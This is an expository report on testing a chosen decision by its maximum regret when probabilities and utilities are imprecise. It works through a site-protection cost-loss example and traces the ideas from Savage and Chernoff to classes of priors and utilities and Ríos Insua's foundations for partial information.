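# Testing a Chosen Decision by Its Maximum Regret When Probabilities and Utilities Are Imprecise

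## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Decision analysis is a method for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. The analyst lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, then assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each combination of action and state. A utility is a number for how much the decision maker values the result. The analyst then recommends the action with the highest expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states.

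The recommendation depends on those numbers, and few decision makers can state them exactly. Someone who thinks a site has about a one-in-eight chance of flooding this year may have no good reason to prefer 0.12 to 0.10 or 0.15. In a robust decision analysis, the analyst replaces each exact input with a set of acceptable ones. For each combination of inputs from these sets, the analyst calculates how much expected utility the recommended action loses compared with the best action for those inputs. The largest such loss is the recommended action's maximum regret. If it is small, the exact numbers hardly matter, but if it is large, the decision maker needs better information or perhaps a different action. In recent years analysts have applied the test to defences against terrorists and hackers, where the least certain inputs are the opponent's aims and beliefs.

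### Expected utility in a small example

Suppose the owner of a site can pay 10 to protect it against some harmful event, such as a storm. Protection prevents all the damage. Without it, the owner loses an amount L if the event occurs, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. There are two actions (protect or not) and two states (event or no event). Let utility be minus the cost. Protecting has a utility of −10 in both states, so its expected utility is −10 whatever p and L are. Not protecting has a utility of −L if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is −pL. Protecting is therefore better when pL exceeds 10, that is, when p exceeds 10/L.

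Meteorologists call this set-up the cost-loss model. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses it to study warnings of rare hazards. Someone with no useful forecast does best on average by always acting when the event's probability is above the ratio of cost to loss, and never acting when it is below.

The owner's best estimates, called the nominal inputs, are p = 0.12 and L = 100. At these values, going without protection costs 12 on average and protecting costs 10, so protecting is the recommended action. This is the chosen decision, whose stability is in question.

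Now suppose the owner can say only that the probability p is between 0.05 and 0.20 and the loss L is between 80 and 150. Each value of p determines one probability distribution over the two states, so the interval for p gives a class of priors, the set of distributions that fit what the owner believes. Each value of L determines one utility function, so the interval for L gives a class of utilities. An input pair is one member of each class, and the owner allows any p in its interval to be paired with any L in its interval. Intervals are the simplest kind of class, but analysts also use richer families of distributions and functions.

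### Regret and maximum regret

At one input pair, the regret of an action is the expected utility of the best action for that pair minus the expected utility of the action being judged. It is never negative, and it is zero when the action being judged is itself the best. The notion goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In the notation of Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, lightly adapted:

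regret of d at (u, p) = ψ(d\*; u, p) − ψ(d; u, p)

Here ψ(d; u, p) is the expected utility of action d under utility function u and probabilities p, and d\* is the best action under the same u and p. For the site owner, protecting has a regret of 10 − pL when pL is below 10, and zero otherwise. Not protecting has a regret of pL − 10 when pL is above 10, and zero otherwise.

| p | L | Average cost without protection (pL) | Best action | Regret of protecting | Regret of not protecting |
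|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (nominal) | 100 (nominal) | 12 | Protect | 0 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 8 | Do not protect | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | Do not protect | 6 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | Protect | 0 | 20 |

An action's maximum regret is the largest regret it has at any input pair in the classes. The regret of protecting grows as pL shrinks, so it is largest when both inputs are at their lowest, p = 0.05 and L = 80, where it equals 6. The maximum regret of not protecting is 20, at the highest inputs, p = 0.20 and L = 150. The minimax regret decision is the action with the smallest maximum regret, which here is protecting.

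Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a rule for choosing between two actions whose results lie within known bounds, and it yields the same figures. The maximum regret of protecting is the best result of not protecting (−4) minus the worst result of protecting (−10), which is 6. The maximum regret of not protecting is the best result of protecting (−10) minus the worst result of not protecting (−30), which is 20. Under the rule, the better choice is the action with the smaller maximum regret, which here is protecting. Manski uses "state of nature" for everything the decision maker does not know, so an input pair such as (0.05, 80) counts as one state.

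The regret in the table compares expected utilities, not outcomes. If the true inputs are 0.12 and 100, an owner who protects has zero regret whether or not a storm comes. In hindsight, an owner who protects and then sees a calm year has spent 10 unnecessarily, and one who goes unprotected and takes a hit of 100 has lost 90 more than necessary, but neither figure is regret in this sense.

### Whether the best action changes, and how much is lost

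Protecting is no longer the best action when pL is below 10. At the nominal loss of 100, this happens if the probability falls from 0.12 to just under 0.10. An analyst who asks only whether the recommendation could change will therefore call it fragile. But at p = 0.09, an owner who protects anyway loses an average of 1 compared with not protecting, and the worst case the classes allow is an average loss of 6.

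The gap between the two findings has a general cause. The best action switches exactly where two actions have equal expected utility, so the regret is zero at that point and grows only as the inputs move further past it. Even if the best action switches close to the nominal values, the regret may be small. The maximum regret depends on how far the classes extend past the switching point and how steeply the expected utilities diverge there.

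A choice can be sensitive to an input even when knowing that input exactly would be worth little. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, showed this by re-examining a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysis recommended surgery followed by radiation, worth 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. It concluded, from graphs of where the recommendation switched, that the choice was sensitive to five of the inputs. Felli and Hazen computed what it would be worth to know each input exactly before choosing. For each of the five, it was worth less than a week and a half, or under 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The input most worth knowing was one that the original analysis had not flagged. They argue that a sound measure has to answer both parts of the question "How likely and with what effect?" Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity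 Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, had already objected that the usual measures dealt only with the likelihood that a decision would change.

The site owner could apply their measure too, but it requires a probability distribution over the inputs. Suppose the owner treats every p and every L in the two intervals as equally likely, and p and L as independent. Protecting is then the wrong choice about 27% of the time, and when it is wrong it loses about 2.3 on average. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of about 0.6 over all cases, which is what perfect knowledge of p and L would be worth. Unlike these figures, the choice's maximum regret of 6 does not depend on the assumed distribution.

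### Testing a decision and choosing one

To judge a decision by its maximum regret, the decision maker needs a tolerance, which is the largest maximum regret he or she will accept before calling the decision unstable. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the tolerance as a cut-off, so the chosen decision fails if its regret at any input pair exceeds it. Protecting has a maximum regret of 6, so an owner with a tolerance of 8 can go ahead, but an owner with a tolerance of 5 cannot yet.

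No theorem determines the tolerance. For Ríos Insua and colleagues, "small" means small relative to the problem and to the decision maker's own perception of it. The tolerance must also be on the same scale as the utilities, because doubling every utility doubles every regret without changing any recommendation. In the example, utility is money, and every utility function in the class gives 0 to an undamaged, unprotected site and −10 to a protected one, so a unit of regret means the same thing at every pair.

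Testing a decision already chosen is a different task from using regret to choose one. The test computes the maximum regret of the chosen decision and compares it with the tolerance. To choose by regret, the analyst computes the maximum regret of every action and takes the action with the smallest, called the minimax regret decision. In the example, protecting is both the recommended decision and the minimax regret decision, but the two can differ. If the price of protection rose to 14 with everything else unchanged, the analysis at the nominal inputs would recommend going without, since 12 is less than 14. Going without would have a maximum regret of 16 and protecting one of 10, so protecting would still be the minimax regret decision. For an owner with a tolerance of 18, going without would pass the test, and there would be no need to look for a better action. For an owner with a tolerance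 of 8, both actions would fail, including the minimax regret decision.

In the procedure of Ríos Insua and colleagues, the analyst first tests the recommendation. If it fails, the analyst uses more information to narrow the classes. The analyst falls back on a rule such as minimax regret only when the classes can't be narrowed further, because such a rule gives a decision without making it stable.

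The minimax regret decision is also easy to confuse with the maximin decision, which is the action with the best worst case. Manski notes that the two agree only in special cases. The site owner's choice at a price of 10 is one of these, since both rules favor protecting. At a price of 20, protecting still has the better worst case (−20 against −30), but its maximum regret is 16, against 10 for going without, so minimax regret favors going without. The rules can differ because maximin uses only each action's worst case, while regret also counts what the owner overpays when protection turns out not to be worth its price.

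The set of available actions also matters. Manski describes planners who can split a population between two treatments, and the same arithmetic applies to an owner of many sites that all face the same p and L. With protection back at 10 per site, maximum regret is lowest when 6/26 of the sites, about 23%, are left unprotected. It is then about 4.6 per site, compared with 6 for protecting them all, because some sites get the better action whichever one that turns out to be. An owner with a tolerance of 5 could not accept full protection but could accept this split.

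### Why the classes need no probabilities, and why their width matters

Maximum regret does not require a distribution over the classes, because finding the largest number in a set only requires knowing which numbers are in it. The owner still uses a probability p for the event, but never has to say how likely p is to be 0.05 rather than 0.15. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the average regret of protecting is at most 6 under any distribution over the pairs, and it was 0.6 with equal weights.

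An action's maximum regret is its greatest shortfall from the best available choice across the set of possibilities considered. If it is small, the action is close to optimal everywhere in that set. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) argues for maximum regret on the grounds that averaging is fine when the decision maker has a credible distribution to average over, but in many real decisions there is none.

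The owner does have to supply the set, and the answer depends on it. Widening the set can never lower a maximum regret, because all the old pairs remain in it. If the lower end of p drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the maximum regret of protecting rises from 6 to 8.4. If the lower end drops to zero, the maximum regret is 10, the full price of protection and the most it can be. Raising the upper end of L from 150 to 300 leaves the maximum regret of protecting at 6 but increases that of going without from 20 to 50.

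The owner can use the same arithmetic to decide what to find out. Establishing that the loss is at least 100 cuts the maximum regret of protecting only from 6 to 5. Establishing that the probability is at least 0.10 cuts it to 2, and a lower bound of 0.125 cuts it to zero. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) apply this idea in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* to software that recommends products to users whose utilities are known only within bounds. When loose bounds leave the maximum regret too high, the software asks the user questions chosen to reduce it quickly, and it can often stop well before the user's preferences are fully known.

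A class can be too narrow or too wide. Had the owner insisted on p between 0.11 and 0.13 and L between 95 and 105, the average cost without protection would never fall below 10.45. Protecting would have a maximum regret of zero, and going without would seem not worth considering. If the truth were then p = 0.05 and L = 80, protecting would cost 6 more on average than going without, a loss that the calculation had ruled out. An owner who instead admits every p from 0 to 1 will always find that protecting could waste its whole price, and will learn nothing. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, explain that too small a set makes reasonable actions look dominated (never better and sometimes worse than some alternative), while too large a set fails to rule out poor actions.

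They blame the all-or-nothing boundary, which puts each possibility either fully in the set or fully out. They propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regret by that degree before taking the maximum. Suppose the owner gives every pair with p below 0.08 a membership of one half and every other pair a membership of 1. The regret of 6 at p = 0.05 and L = 80 then counts as 3, and the largest weighted regret of protecting becomes 3.6, at p = 0.08 and L = 80. The owner still has to choose the degrees, but unlike probabilities they need not add up to one, so the owner can lower one without raising another.

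## Regret and the first sensitivity tests, 1951 to 1969

Regret began as a fix for Wald's maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used maximin in a general theory of choosing among actions when nobody can give probabilities to the states of the world. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, objected that the rule was ultra-pessimistic and could lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

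In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives the example of a man about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a utility of −1 whether or not the ladder is defective. Using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Suppose he can also test the ladder for free, with a test that is right nine times in ten, and use it only if it passes.

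| Action | Expected utility if defective | Expected utility if sound | Worst result | Regret if defective | Regret if sound | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Use it untested | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Use it only if it passes the test | −1.9 | 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The maximin choice is to throw the ladder away, and a more accurate test does not change this. Even if the test is right 999 times in 1,000, a man who relies on it averages −1.009 when the ladder is defective, which is worse than the −1 he gets by throwing it away. Regret leaves out the loss he cannot avoid. If the ladder is defective, he loses at least 1 whatever he does, so only losses beyond that count against an action. By this measure, relying on the test is the best of the three actions.

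Savage gave Wald much of the credit for the idea. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best available result is zero in every state, so Wald's minimax rule and the minimax regret rule always agree. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he thought it was emotional and likely to suggest that the decision maker eventually learns how large it was. He called the quantity "loss", but later writers kept "regret".

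### Why a small maximum regret is a defence

Savage thought minimax regret was a poor rule in some cases. He imagined someone in the 1950s offered an even-money bet that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Accepting and refusing have the same maximum regret, and tossing a coin to decide halves it, so the minimax regret choice is the coin toss. Savage expected his readers to see at once that the bet was a bad one, but the rule makes no use of anything they know about cars.

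Savage found the rule acceptable when the maximum regret it leaves is small. He imagined a friend with a broker's tip urging a different action. The decision maker can answer that the most he can lose by his own choice is some small amount, whatever the truth turns out to be, and that the friend's choice has no such limit. If the friend points out that the decision maker's own probabilities favor the other action, he can still answer that those probabilities are too vague to act on. An analyst who has shown that a chosen decision has a small maximum regret can give the same answer to anyone who doubts the nominal probabilities.

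In the ladder table, each column is a state of the world. The test in this report's opening section needs a column for each set of probabilities, and Savage supplied that version too. He pictured a group that must choose one action together, whose members share a utility function but hold different probabilities. Each member judges an action by its regret under his or her own probabilities, so this is regret over a class of priors, with one prior for each member. Suppose the site in the protection example had three owners who put the probability of the event at 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, and the loss L were 100. The regret of protecting would then be 5, 0 and 0 for the three owners respectively, and the regret of not protecting would be 0, 2 and 10.

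Savage called the group rule flagrantly undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. But he mainly had in mind a loose group, such as all the specialists in a field. A single investigator would imagine the range of opinions these specialists might reasonably hold, leaving out those they would agree were absurd. An analyst does much the same when choosing a class of priors.

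### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that adding an action can change the minimax regret choice even when the new action is not chosen. Suppose a neighbor offers the site owner 12 to store goods worth 120. The protective works would fill the storage space, so the owner can accept only by going without protection, and must pay for the goods if they are destroyed. L stays at 100, so storing the goods brings in 12 for certain and costs 220 if the event occurs. The probability p lies between 0.05 and 0.20. Each action's regret is largest at one end of that interval, so checking the two ends is enough.

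| Action | Expected utility at p = 0.05 | Expected utility at p = 0.20 | Maximum regret without the offer | Maximum regret with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | −10 | −10 | 5 | 11 |
| Go without | −5 | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Go without and store the goods | 1 | −32 | not available | 22 |

Protecting is the minimax regret decision until the neighbor makes the offer. An owner who follows the rule then rejects the offer and also decides not to protect. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

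Savage replied that nobody claimed the rule picked the best action. It was a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is too hard to pin down. To avoid the problem, a rule must rank all actions in a fixed order, and if that ranking also meets Savage's other requirements for rational preference, using it amounts to having probabilities. The maximin rule ranks actions in a fixed order but violates those other requirements. Savage found the behavior unremarkable in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose is available.

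Chernoff listed the properties that an objective criterion should have and found that no criterion had them all. When he dropped one property, the only criterion that had the rest was to treat every state as equally likely. Twenty years later, Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight such properties. None of the common criteria satisfies all eight. A modified form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gave examples to show that the conditions are needed.

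### What the objection means for testing a fixed decision

An analyst who tests a decision by its regret still chooses it by expected utility. In the example, at the nominal p of 0.12, protecting has an expected utility of −10, going without −12 and storing the goods −14.4, so protecting is recommended both before and after the offer. A new action can replace the recommendation only if its expected utility is higher at the nominal inputs.

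The offer does change the result of the test. At each input pair, a new action can raise the best available expected utility or leave it alone, and it has no effect on the chosen decision's own. So the chosen decision's maximum regret can only stay the same or go up:

new maximum regret = the larger of (old maximum regret) and (the new action's largest advantage over the chosen decision at any input pair)

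The goods' advantage over protecting is largest at p = 0.05, where it is 1 − (−10) = 11, so the maximum regret of protecting rises from 5 to 11. An owner with a tolerance of 8 would have accepted protection before the offer but not after it. This is consistent, because at low values of p the owner now has a better use for the site.

Because the change can go only one way, a decision that fails against a short list of actions will also fail against every longer list. A pass holds only for the actions the analyst thought to include. Anyone who wants a decision to look stable can leave out its strongest rivals, and a decision with no rivals has zero regret everywhere. (All this assumes that the new action leaves the owner's beliefs alone. If the neighbor's offer is a sign that the neighbor knows the site to be safe, the class of priors should change as well.)

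Chernoff also complained that under minimax regret a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a considerable advantage in another. Savage described an example, which he credited to Herman Rubin. A statistician estimates a proportion from 100,000 observations and is penalized by the square of the error. The obvious estimate, the sample proportion, has a maximum regret about 0.6% above the lowest that any estimate can achieve. The minimax regret estimate is pulled slightly toward one half, and it does better only if the true proportion is within about 0.04 of one half. Savage reported that many people would keep the obvious estimate, and he counted the case as a valid objection to the rule. The case does little harm to the test, because the obvious estimate passes under any tolerance more than 0.6% above the minimum.

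Chernoff's remaining objection applies fully to the maximum regret test. He doubted that a drop in utility from 5 to 3 is equivalent to a drop from 11 to 9, but the test treats them as equal.

### The nearest troublesome prior

In the 1960s, operations researchers started instead from the recommended action and asked how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the recommendation. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived a mathematical expression for a decision's sensitivity to subjective probabilities and suggested a way to choose when the sensitivity is high. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors: A Reexamination*, outlined six ways to help a decision maker who is not satisfied with the probabilities he has assigned. They developed one in detail, with an iterative algorithm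 for finding the smallest change in the probabilities that makes a different action best.

For the site owner with L = 100, the smallest such change is 0.02, from p = 0.12 to p = 0.10. But regret at the switching point is zero, so this distance doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, adapted the method to address this by looking for the nearest prior at which the best decision's expected utility exceeds the chosen one's by a fixed amount ε. At every nearer prior, the chosen decision is "ε-Bayes", meaning that its expected utility is within ε of the best available. Donald Pierce had already worked on a method of this kind in his 1965 dissertation, with Leroy Folks as his adviser.

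If ε is the owner's tolerance, this is the maximum regret test in reverse. Suppose the tolerance is 3. Protecting has a regret of 10 − 100p when p is below 0.10, which reaches 3 at p = 0.07. The nearest troublesome probability is therefore 0.07, which is 0.05 below the nominal 0.12. The maximum regret test starts instead with a class of priors, here every p within a distance r of 0.12. The worst member for protecting is p = 0.12 − r, so the maximum regret is 10 − 100(0.12 − r), or 100r − 2, once r is at least 0.02. This equals 3 when r = 0.05, the same distance as before.

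| Nearest probability at which regret reaches the amount on the right | Distance from 0.12 | Maximum regret within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 10 |

The distance to a rival action has a simple form when there are only two states:

distance = (tolerance + the chosen decision's advantage at the nominal inputs) ÷ (the rival's gain per unit of change in p)

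For going without, this is (3 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.05. For storing the neighbor's goods, it is (3 + 4.4) ÷ 220, or about 0.034. The offer brings the nearest troublesome prior closer, just as it raised the maximum regret. With more than two states, each rival has its own region of priors where it would gain at least the tolerance. The analyst finds the nearest point in each region and keeps the closest of these points.

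With this version, the analyst does not have to choose a class of priors in advance. Someone still has to judge afterwards whether an error of 0.05 is plausible, and the distance can be misleading. Suppose that at a second site the event has a probability of 0.001 and would cost 12,000. The average cost without protection is still 12, and protection still costs 10. Regret reaches 3 when the probability falls to about 0.00058, a distance of only 0.0004. Measured by distance, this decision looks 120 times as fragile as the first, but in both cases the probability has to fall to seven twelfths of its nominal value. For rare events, people's errors are often closer to proportional than to absolute.

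Pierce and Folks also studied the prior both before and after an experiment, and the results can differ a good deal. Suppose the owner can wait for a forecast, which gives a warning 80% of the time when the event is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. At p = 0.12, the best plan is to protect only after a warning. Before the forecast arrives, this plan has an average cost of 2 + 26p, and its regret reaches 3 only if p is as high as 0.42. After a warning, the regret of protecting reaches 3 if p was really about 0.018. These values are 0.30 and 0.10 away from 0.12. They differ because the cost of protecting unnecessarily counts in full after a warning, but beforehand it is weighted by how often warnings come.

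These tests varied the probabilities and held the utilities fixed. Savage had already conceded that utilities can be as vague as probabilities. He thought the problem was less serious when money or lives saved could be used in place of utility, when a decision depended only on rough features of the utilities, or when the only possible results were success and failure. For the site owner, the maximum regret of protecting is 3 when the probability can vary by up to 0.05 from its nominal value. It rises to 4.4 if L can also fall to 80.

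### Flat maxima

A decision often has a small regret even when the probabilities used to choose it are noticeably wrong. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. It arises when the decision is a quantity that can be adjusted smoothly, because a smooth curve of expected utility is nearly level at its top.

Savage discusses a forecasting problem that shows the effect exactly. A person must state a probability q that a coin will land heads. The fine is (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average fine is p(1 − p) plus (q − p)². The first part is unavoidable, so the second part is the regret. Someone who states 0.12 when the truth is 0.07 pays on average 0.0025 more than the unavoidable 0.0651, or about 4% extra. Halving the error would cut the regret to a quarter. Savage thought a penalty proportional to the square of the error was a reasonable rule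 of thumb in many estimation problems.

The site owner would benefit in the same way if they could buy any amount of protection. Suppose every 3 spent halves the expected damage. At p = 0.12 and L = 100, the best amount to spend is about 4.4. The table compares the regret of spending 4.4 with the regret of buying the original all-or-nothing protection, which costs 10.

| True p | Regret of all-or-nothing protection | Regret of spending 4.4 |
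|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.26 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 |

Spending 4.4 is optimal only at p = 0.12, so it would count as more fragile than buying full protection in a test of whether the best action changes. But its maximum regret over the interval from 0.05 to 0.20 is 1.26, compared with 5 for full protection.

The flatness fails when the choice is all or nothing, as in the middle column. Once p is below 0.10, regret immediately starts rising by 1 for each further drop of 0.01. The flatness also fails for large errors. If the event cannot happen, all 4.4 is wasted. And it can fail for small errors when results depend on a threshold. Suppose a flood wall costing 4 stops water up to 1 meter, a wall costing 5 stops water up to 1.2 meters, and any water over the top does the full damage of 100. An owner who expects a flood of 1 meter builds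 the cheaper wall. If a flood would actually reach 1.1 meters, the average cost is 4 + 12 = 16 instead of 5, so a 10% error in the height causes a regret of 11.

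## Classes of priors and utilities from the 1980s

A Bayesian statistician updates a prior distribution over an unknown quantity with data to get a posterior distribution, so the result depends on the prior. I. J. Good had argued that vague prior knowledge calls for a whole class of distributions, and James Berger revived the idea in 1984. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quoted Berger's position that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would give roughly the same one. Nobody can list every reasonable prior, so Lavine described classes that could stand in for them. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, explains that analysts usually check robustness by calculating how much the posterior result changes as the prior varies over the class. A small range means the result is robust.

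Most of this work varied the prior and kept the model of the data fixed. Errors in the model typically matter more, but Pericchi (1998) defended this choice in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, arguing that people see the prior as the weakest part of an analysis and that statisticians already have other tools for choosing between models.

Pericchi also distinguished two ways of interpreting a class of priors. In the robust Bayesian interpretation, each prior in the class must be one that someone could sensibly hold. In the other, only the class as a whole must be reasonable, for instance as a representation of near-ignorance, and some of its priors may be odd. A worst-case test needs the first interpretation, because a single absurd prior can produce the worst case.

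### What each class of priors expresses

Suppose the event at the owner's site is a flood that does 100 in damage per meter of water. The nominal prior gives an 8% chance of a flood up to 1 meter deep, a 4% chance of one between 1 and 3 meters, and an 88% chance of none. Within each range, all depths are equally likely. The average loss is 0.08 × 50 + 0.04 × 200 = 12, as before, and full protection still costs 10.

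A **parametric class** keeps one family of distributions and lets its parameters vary over intervals:

Γ = {π(θ | λ) : λ₁ ≤ λ ≤ λ₂}

The owner who put p between 0.05 and 0.20 was using a class of priors that fixes the distribution's shape but not its parameters. Another owner might say that flood depth follows an exponential distribution with a mean between 0.8 and 1.2 meters, which puts the average loss between 9.6 and 14.4. Such classes are easy to explain and compute with, but they may be too narrow. Every exponential distribution makes shallow floods more likely than deep ones, so this class is wrong for an owner who doubts that.

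A **quantile class** fixes or bounds the probability of chosen ranges and leaves everything else open:

Γ = {π : αᵢ ≤ π(Θᵢ) ≤ βᵢ for i = 1, …, m}

Here the owner can say how likely each range is, but not what happens inside it. People find such judgments natural, but Pericchi warned that the class includes very wild priors. If the owner fixes only the 8% and the 4%, the average loss can be anywhere from 4 to 20. It is 4 only if every small flood is barely a puddle and every large one stops at 1 meter. If the owner adds that a deeper flood is never more likely than a shallower one, the average loss must lie between 8 and 12. It is 8 when a third of floods are puddles and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 2 meters. Shape constraints like this one make the class more sensible but the computation harder.

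A **contamination class** mixes the nominal prior π₀ with a share ε of some other distribution q:

Γ = {(1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q in Q}

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, described ε as the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in the nominal prior. They considered allowing the contaminating distribution q to be any distribution, only a symmetric one with a single peak, or only one that leaves the mixture with a single peak. If q can be any distribution, the probability of an event with nominal probability p₀ ranges from (1 − ε)p₀ to (1 − ε)p₀ + ε.

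A **density band**, or density-ratio class, puts a floor and a ceiling on the weight of each possibility:

Γ = {π : L(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ U(θ)}

The weights need not add up to one, because the analyst rescales them afterwards. If the upper bound U is twice the lower bound L everywhere, the analyst is judging that their relative odds could be off by a factor of two. Choosing L and U can be very difficult. Pericchi and Walley suggested using an assessed prior as L and a "non-informative" one as U, scaled so that the two are equal where L is highest.

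The last two classes behave very differently for rare events. The table compares them with the class used earlier to find the nearest troublesome prior, which keeps every probability within a fixed distance of its nominal value. *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua, 2003) used the general form of that class, based on total variation distance. At the second site, the event has a nominal probability of 0.001 and would cost 12,000. The last column is for the same site after the forecast described earlier, which gives a warning before 80% of events and on 20% of other occasions.

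| Class | Nominal p = 0.12 | Nominal p = 0.001 | Nominal p = 0.001, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of nominal | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.051 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.108 to 0.208 | 0.0009 to 0.101 | 0.004 to 0.31 |
| Density band, U = 2L | 0.064 to 0.214 | 0.0005 to 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.008 |

Protection is worth its price when the probability of the danger is above 0.10 at the first site and above about 0.00083 at the second. Protecting is therefore the best action at both sites for every prior in the contamination class, but not for every prior in the other two classes. Contamination can raise a probability by up to 0.1 but can lower it by only a tenth of its value, so it barely tests the possibility that the owner has overestimated a rare danger. A band suits an owner with that worry better.

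The last column illustrates Pericchi's observation that classes built around a nominal prior become less precise when the data conflict with that prior. A warning of a one-in-a-thousand event is such a conflict, and it triples the width of the range under contamination. The density band avoids this loss of precision because Bayes' theorem multiplies every member's odds by the same factor, so the spread in the odds stays at a factor of four.

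Pericchi listed four properties that Berger wanted in a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extendable to problems with many unknowns. The quantile class is easy to elicit and interpret but extends badly to problems with many unknowns. For those problems, Pericchi recommended mixture classes, which average a family of distributions over its parameters and so contain only smooth priors.

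### Classes of utilities

Analysts build classes of utilities in much the same way. By convention the worst consequence has a utility of 0 and the best has 1. A utility of 0.7 then means that the decision maker is indifferent between that consequence for certain and a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst. Someone who prefers the consequence to a 60% chance, but would give it up for a 75% chance, has supplied **bounds at a chosen consequence**:

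U = {u : aᵢ ≤ u(cᵢ) ≤ bᵢ for each chosen consequence cᵢ}

**Order constraints** specify only which of two consequences is better, u(c₁) ≥ u(c₂), and they matter most when the bounds on the two utilities overlap. Ruggeri and colleagues also used a neighborhood of a nominal utility function, the set of all functions within a fixed distance of it at every consequence.

A **parametric family** fixes the shape and leaves a coefficient uncertain. A common choice for costs is the exponential form, where c measures aversion to risk:

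u(cost) = −(e^(c × cost) − 1) / c

As c approaches zero, this utility becomes minus the cost, which is the utility used so far. If the most an owner would pay to avoid a 50–50 chance of losing 100 is between 50 and 62, then c is between 0 and about 0.01. For a loss of 100, raising c from zero to 0.01 lowers the probability above which protection is worthwhile from 0.10 to about 0.061. Protecting is therefore best for every c in the class at the nominal probability of 0.12, but at 0.08 the best choice depends on c. The analyst has to put all the functions on the same 0-to-1 scale before comparing utility differences across values of c.

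### What follows if some options cannot be compared

Standard theory derives a single probability distribution and a single utility function from axioms about a person's judgments, including completeness, which requires the person to rank every pair of options. Girón and Ríos (1980), in *Quasi-Bayesian behaviour*, dropped completeness and found that the remaining theory is coherent and includes Bayesian theory as a special case. David Ríos Insua (1990), in *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information*, worked out what replaces exact probabilities and utilities in problems with finitely many actions and states.

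He treated beliefs first. The decision maker says of some pairs of events that one is at most as likely as the other. These statements must be transitive, the impossible event must rank below the certain one, and a balancing condition must hold. The condition applies to two equally long lists of events in which each state appears as often in one list as in the other. If every event in the first list except the last is at most as likely as its counterpart in the second, then the last event in the second list must be at most as likely as the last event in the first. For example, the lists "storm; flood or fire" and "flood; storm or fire" each contain storm, flood and fire once. If a storm is at most as likely as a flood, then "storm or fire" must be at most as likely as "flood or fire". A person who denied this would value two sets of bets differently although they pay the same in every state.

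Preferences are treated similarly. The decision maker ranks some pairs of lotteries over the consequences. The ranking must be transitive, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change their order. Continuity requires that if one mixture is at least as good as another however small the share of its first lottery, it is still at least as good when that share is zero.

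Under these conditions Ríos Insua proved that there is a family P of probability distributions and a family U of utility functions such that

action a is at most as preferred as action b exactly when E(u, p(a)) ≤ E(u, p(b)) for every u in U and every p in P

where E(u, p(a)) is the expected utility of a. Any utility function may go with any distribution. It is as if Savage's group had to be unanimous, with one imaginary member for each input pair. An exact analysis is the case in which the group has one member.

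With p between 0.05 and 0.20 and L between 80 and 150, the site owner has no preference between protecting and going without, but is not indifferent. An indifferent person would choose whichever action became a penny cheaper, whereas the owner still could not rank the two if the price of protection fell from 10 to 9.90.

### Nondominated and potentially optimal actions

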